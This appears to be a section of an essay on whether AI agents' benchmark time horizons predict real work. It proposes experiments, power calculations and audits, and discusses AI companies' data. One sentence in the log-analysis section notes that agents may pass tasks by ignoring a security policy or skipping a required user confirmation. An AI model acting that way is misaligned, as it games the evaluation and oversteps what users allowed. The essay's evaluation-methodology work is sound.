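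Erdil's forecast could hold even if skills transfer very well. Agents might do every research task they had practiced, and many they hadn't, but progress could still slow because experiments need more computing power. Kokotajlo's forecast doesn't require current agents to handle every kind of work, because he expects automated research to remove limitations such as their need for large amounts of data. Erdil predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on the online store Steam and control robots at roughly human speed in simple tasks such as folding laundry.

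## Experiments that would test the assumption

Forecasters have to guess how benchmark scores translate to performance on real work because few researchers have measured the relationship directly. A test's *predictive validity* is how well its scores predict a later outcome. Psychologists usually express it as a correlation, which is 0 if the scores don't help predict the outcome and 1 if the outcome rises exactly in line with them.

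Better statistics can't replace this measurement. Nguyen and Fithian list five sets of questions that determine whether a time horizon measures what people want it to. The first is whether solving the test tasks means an agent is capable in the intended sense. They assume it does, and test only how human time relates to difficulty.

### What hiring tests predict

Employers also use short tests to predict performance over long periods of work. In a work-sample test, an applicant does a small piece of the job, such as repairing a faulty engine. Schmidt and Hunter's widely cited 1998 summary put the correlation between work-sample scores and job performance at 0.54. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) lowered the estimate to 0.33.

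| Test | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |

A correlation of 0.33 is useful but modest. If scores and performance follow bell curves, someone from the top half of the test has about a 61% chance of being in the top half of performers, compared with 50% for someone picked at random. Under the older figure, that chance would be 68%.

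Many of the old estimates were too high because of how researchers corrected for *range restriction*. Employers turn the weakest applicants away, so employees vary less than applicants do, and this narrower range lowers the correlation. As Sackett, Zhang and colleagues explain in a later article, researchers measured this effect in studies of applicants, where it can be large, and applied the same correction to studies of existing employees, where it is usually small. The new figure for work samples also comes from newer data, an analysis of 54 studies that replaced a 1974 review. In 53 of the 54, researchers tested people who already had the job, so even this figure is mostly not based on tests of prediction in the strict sense.

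The yardstick only partly applies to AI. An agent can attempt hundreds of test tasks, so luck affects its score less than it affects a job applicant's. But an applicant who can repair an engine can probably also tell when a customer is confused, while an agent that scores well may lack ordinary abilities like that.

Employers also mostly need a ranking, while forecasters need a success rate. If every agent's success rate were 40 percentage points lower at work than on a benchmark, the correlation between the two would be 1, but a forecast that took the benchmark scores literally would be far too high.

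Range restriction affects AI comparisons too. Pass rates on CoworkerBench, the simulated workday, correlated at 0.93 with Epoch AI's index. If a company were choosing only among top models, and their index scores had a quarter of the spread, the correlation would fall to about 0.53 by the standard formula.

This may help explain a disagreement about rankings. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports that researchers can predict how agents will rank even where they can't predict scores. Dhaval Patel (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, argues that rankings based on total scores don't carry over to unfamiliar settings, and points to competitions in which public and hidden tests ranked the entrants differently. Both could be right if rankings are stable across a wide range of agents but unstable among agents with similar scores. Measuring how often an agent succeeds at real work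 requires different experiments, because neither a stable ranking nor a high correlation would show it.

### Testing at up to 16 times the training length

Researchers could train one copy of a model on software tasks that take a person up to two hours and give a second copy the same amount of unrelated training. Both copies would then attempt new tasks that take a person 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 hours. Some would be in software and some in an unfamiliar field such as bookkeeping, with different tools and a different grader. Researchers would measure the difference in success between the copies at each length.

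Most existing studies stop at about twice the training length. Testing on longer tasks makes it much easier to distinguish the two agents in the earlier example, one with a constant rate of unrecoverable mistakes and one that mostly recovers. At four times the training length, the agents would succeed 66% and 73% of the time, and researchers would need about 630 tasks per agent to tell them apart reliably. At 16 times the training length, the rates would be 19% and 59%, and 22 tasks per agent would be enough. Each task would be four times as long, but the total work would be a seventh as much.

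The main confounder is that long tasks also involve kinds of work that short ones never require. Researchers could build half of the long tasks by extending short ones and take the other half from real projects. An agent that does well only on the extended tasks can work for longer but can't handle the new kinds of work. The starting model also must not have practiced on long tasks, because a task at "16 times the training length" may then be no longer than ones it has trained on before.

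Both copies will probably succeed less often on longer tasks, so a drop in success alone isn't evidence against transfer. Gains in percentage points will tend to shrink too, because training that doubles the odds of success raises a 50% success rate to 67% but a 10% rate only to 18%. The result would support transfer if the trained copy kept its advantage in odds at 16 times the length in both fields. If the advantage disappeared at four times the length, horizon generalization would have failed. If it lasted in software but never appeared in bookkeeping, the training would have taught the agent little beyond how to do longer software tasks.

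### The same subtask in three settings

HandsOffBench compared subtasks done alone with the same subtasks inside a project. Adding a third setting, in which researchers correct all the earlier results before the subtask begins, would show why agents do worse inside projects. The outcome measure is success on the subtask, with the same grader every time. These success rates are invented:

| Setting | Earlier results | Agent's history | Success |
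|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Correct | Short | 60% |
| Inside the project, corrected | Correct | Long | 52% |
| Inside the project, uncorrected | The agent's own | Long | 40% |

Here, the long history lowers the agent's score by eight percentage points, and its own earlier mistakes lower it by another 12. The researchers would have to tell the agent about the corrections, since otherwise its history would not match the files.

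The standalone version can be easier simply because whoever writes its instructions mentions a decision from week one that the agent would otherwise have to remember. Researchers could give the agent the same briefing in all three settings, but that would make the project tidier than a real one.

Small gaps that stay about the same from the first stage of a project to the last would support transfer. If agents did steadily worse in later stages even with corrected results, that would count against transfer, because success on separate subtasks would then be a poor guide to success on long projects.

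### Predictions on record before deployment

A company could publish its predictions before staff start using a new agent. It would list types of work and task lengths, predict a success rate for each from benchmark scores, and define in advance what counts as success and as intervention. Three months later, it would publish the actual rates. The outcome measure would be the average error of the predictions. Dhaval Patel describes a pilot design with this kind of advance registration.

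The predictions should also have to be more accurate than a simple rule, such as assuming that nothing will change. By the earlier calculation, predictions from benchmark horizons were 43 and 47 points too high for OpenAI's two task-length bands in October. Repeating the March results would have been off by 23 and 22 points.

That comparison is retrospective, as is most of the other evidence. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) examines 28 deployments in education, healthcare and software engineering, and reports that systems with strong benchmark results often proved unreliable in use. Cases selected afterward can show that predictions sometimes fail, but not how often.

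The main confounder is that staff may trust the new agent with harder work. The company could reduce this problem by drawing a fixed sample of real tasks before deployment and having the agent attempt those as well.

Small errors in both directions would support the transfer assumption. Predictions that were always 40 points too high would count against taking scores literally, but forecasters could correct for the error if it stayed the same for the next agent. An error that changed unpredictably with each new agent would be much worse, because forecasters could not correct for it.

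### Assigning real tasks by lottery

Field success rates usually cover only the tasks that staff choose to delegate. A company could instead randomly assign tasks from its queue to agents or employees, after excluding those too dangerous to delegate and reporting how many it excluded. Before each assignment, staff would estimate how long a person would need and record whether they would have given the task to an agent. The company would measure success and total human time, including checking and repairs.

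Suppose staff would normally delegate half of the tasks to agents, and agents succeed on 50% of those and 35% of the rest. The company's ordinary field data, which cover only the delegated tasks, would show a 50% success rate, but the rate across all tasks would be 42.5%.

Staff can undermine random assignment by withholding tasks from it. METR (2026) encountered this problem in the later part of its trial of developers' speed. According to *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*, METR's data covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and 30–50% of the developers said they had withheld some tasks. METR estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for returning developers and 4% for new ones, but both 95% confidence intervals extend to a 9% slowdown. METR is changing the trial's design.

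A lottery that draws directly from the queue would give staff less chance to withhold tasks, but they could still take work back from an agent. The company should count each task under its original assignment, because dropping the reassigned ones would again let staff influence which tasks are compared. Counting tasks this way makes differences between agents and people look smaller. If staff took back three in ten of the agents' tasks, a true 20-point difference would appear as about 14 points.

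Measuring time is also difficult when one person runs several agents at once. The company could randomize whole teams by week and compare their total output, but ten teams over 12 weeks would provide only 120 observations, however many tasks they completed.

The result would support the transfer assumption if agents succeeded across all the randomly assigned tasks about as often as benchmarks predicted for work of that length. If they came close to the prediction only on the tasks staff would have delegated, they could still be very useful, but the benchmark score would not describe their performance on the job as a whole.

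### Judging accepted work six months later

Some failures take months to appear. A company could randomly sample the work it accepted in a given month, some by agents and some by people, and have reviewers judge it again six months later without knowing who did it. The reviewers would also see bug reports and repair records. The outcome measure would be the share of the work that is still sound without major repair.

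The company should inspect the sample even if nobody has complained, because a mistake in an invoice will probably be noticed, but one in a report that nobody opens may not be. If agents write more of the unread reports, their work will seem more durable than it is. Employees may also fix an agent's work without telling anyone, so the company needs to count the time they spend doing so.

Suppose reviewers initially accept 90% of the agents' work and 90% of the people's. Six months later, they judge that 85% of the people's accepted work is still sound, but only 60% of the agents'. The first review would have missed a large difference in quality. Similar six-month rates for both groups would support using quick acceptance as a measure of success.

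The agents will be out of date by the time the results arrive, because time horizons roughly triple in six months at METR's latest growth rate. The audit would still be useful if the relation between first and later judgments changes more slowly than the agents do. The company could check this by repeating the audit.

### How many tasks are enough

In the lottery example, researchers have to distinguish a 50% success rate from a 35% one. They usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, known as 80% *power*, and accept a 5% chance of finding one that doesn't exist. The number of independent tasks needed in each group is about

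$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.4775}{0.0225} \approx 166$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and 80% requirements. A slightly more exact formula gives 170. Smaller differences require far more tasks. Distinguishing 50% from 45% would take about 1,560 per group.

The tasks must also be independent, which is hard to achieve even in a large suite. According to METR, its suite of about 230 tasks consists of roughly 80 families of similar tasks. Agents typically attempt each task eight times, but if any two attempts at the same task have a correlation of 0.7, the eight attempts provide only about as much information as 1.4 independent tasks.

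If each task is meant to take a person a month, or 167 working hours, researchers can compare success rates without timing anyone, but they need human times to confirm that length. A METR researcher estimates in *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) that having two people do each of 50 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Having one person do each of 340 month-long tasks would take about 57,000 hours, or 28 working years, and cost around $18 million at the same hourly rate. Nguyen and Fithian put the typical number of human attempts per task at about four, which would bring the cost to around $70 million, not including the cost of designing the tasks.

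Time is a problem even for a company that can afford this. People can work on the tasks in parallel, but each attempt still takes a month, and the researchers have to build and check the tasks first. If the whole process took a year and agents' horizons kept growing at the latest rate, they would be ten times longer by the end. The METR researcher warns that new benchmarks may become too easy before anyone finishes building them.

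Very high reliability is even harder to measure. METR considers about 300 tasks in each range of lengths necessary for a 99% horizon, and a simple calculation gives the same number. An agent that fails 1% of the time has a $0.99^{300}$, or 5%, chance of passing 300 independent tasks in a row. It therefore takes about 300 successes with no failures to be 95% confident that the true success rate is above 99%. For month-long tasks, one human attempt at each would take 25 working years per range.

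The tasks need to be diverse because an agent might handle every common kind of work and still fail at a rare one. They also need to be almost free of faults, and current benchmarks fall far short of this. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* cites a review of ten widely used agent benchmarks. Seven had graders that accepted wrong results or tasks that an agent could pass without the intended skill. Adding more tasks of the same kind reduces random error but does not remove the bias these faults cause.

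### Cheaper substitutes

Estimating how long a task would take a person costs far less than paying people to do it. Random errors in the estimates do little harm. ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in human times widened the confidence intervals of METR's horizons by only 14%. Systematic errors are more serious, because adding tasks doesn't remove them. If tasks estimated to take a month really take a week, a forecast could be wrong by two doublings, or about seven months at the latest doubling rate. Estimated times are therefore good enough for comparing the same subtask in different settings, but risky for claims about how far agents' abilities extend.

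Partial credit provides more information per task than pass-or-fail scoring. Pass-or-fail scores have a standard deviation of 50 points when the agent passes half the time. If partial scores had a standard deviation of 25, researchers could detect a 15-point difference with about 44 tasks per group instead of 170. But that difference would be in the average share of criteria met, and the agent with the higher average might not complete more tasks.

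Researchers can study logs of real use without having to invent tasks. To calculate how much a given horizon speeds up research, METR would need to know how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking results and doing the remaining work themselves. It suggests using logs from coding software or screen recordings, and names automated analysis of agents' transcripts as another way to study productivity.

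Logs can also show how an agent got its result. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes agents that make progress without a matching rise in their scores, and narrow weaknesses that can make a high-scoring agent much less useful. An agent might pass by ignoring a security policy or skipping a confirmation that a real user would require. But logs of ordinary use leave out the tasks that staff never delegated, and don't show how a person would have done on the tasks they do include. Someone also has to decide whether each attempt succeeded.

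Staff surveys are the cheapest option and probably the least reliable. When Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of Anthropic's tests, the company relied on a survey of 16 researchers to conclude that the model couldn't fully automate an entry-level remote researcher's job. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that a survey on model use provided little evidence about risk. It criticized the number of participants and the questions' wording and detail, and noted that people's answers to such questions are poorly calibrated.

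Researchers could also test agents on real projects that someone needs done anyway. One reply to the METR researcher recommends this over building another standard benchmark. The value of the completed project would offset part of the experiment's cost, but later models might learn the solution in training. To compare models fairly, a company would have to give them all the project at the same time, before a solution exists.

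### Data that only AI companies hold

Outside researchers could run the subtask experiment with public models, or organize a lottery at an ordinary company. The length experiment is harder for outsiders, because only the developers of the leading models know which tasks those models were trained on and how long the tasks were. They could use an open model with published training data, but the result might not apply to stronger models.

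AI companies also have the best records of how agents are used at work, including which tasks nobody delegated to them, when people intervened, how long they spent checking the output, and what later happened to the code. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists some of the unpublished evidence that Anthropic shared, such as results from internal monitoring for signs that AI research is speeding up and the questions in its staff survey.

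An auditor with access can only partly make up for this secrecy. In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR had the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted information, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but can't evaluate it themselves. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, which makes independent analysis more important.

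Companies have a reason to hide details of their training methods, since these could help competitors. That reason is much weaker for success rates by task length, the number of tasks behind each rate, and the share of tasks with unclear outcomes. OpenAI has already published success rates by task length without revealing how it trained the agents.
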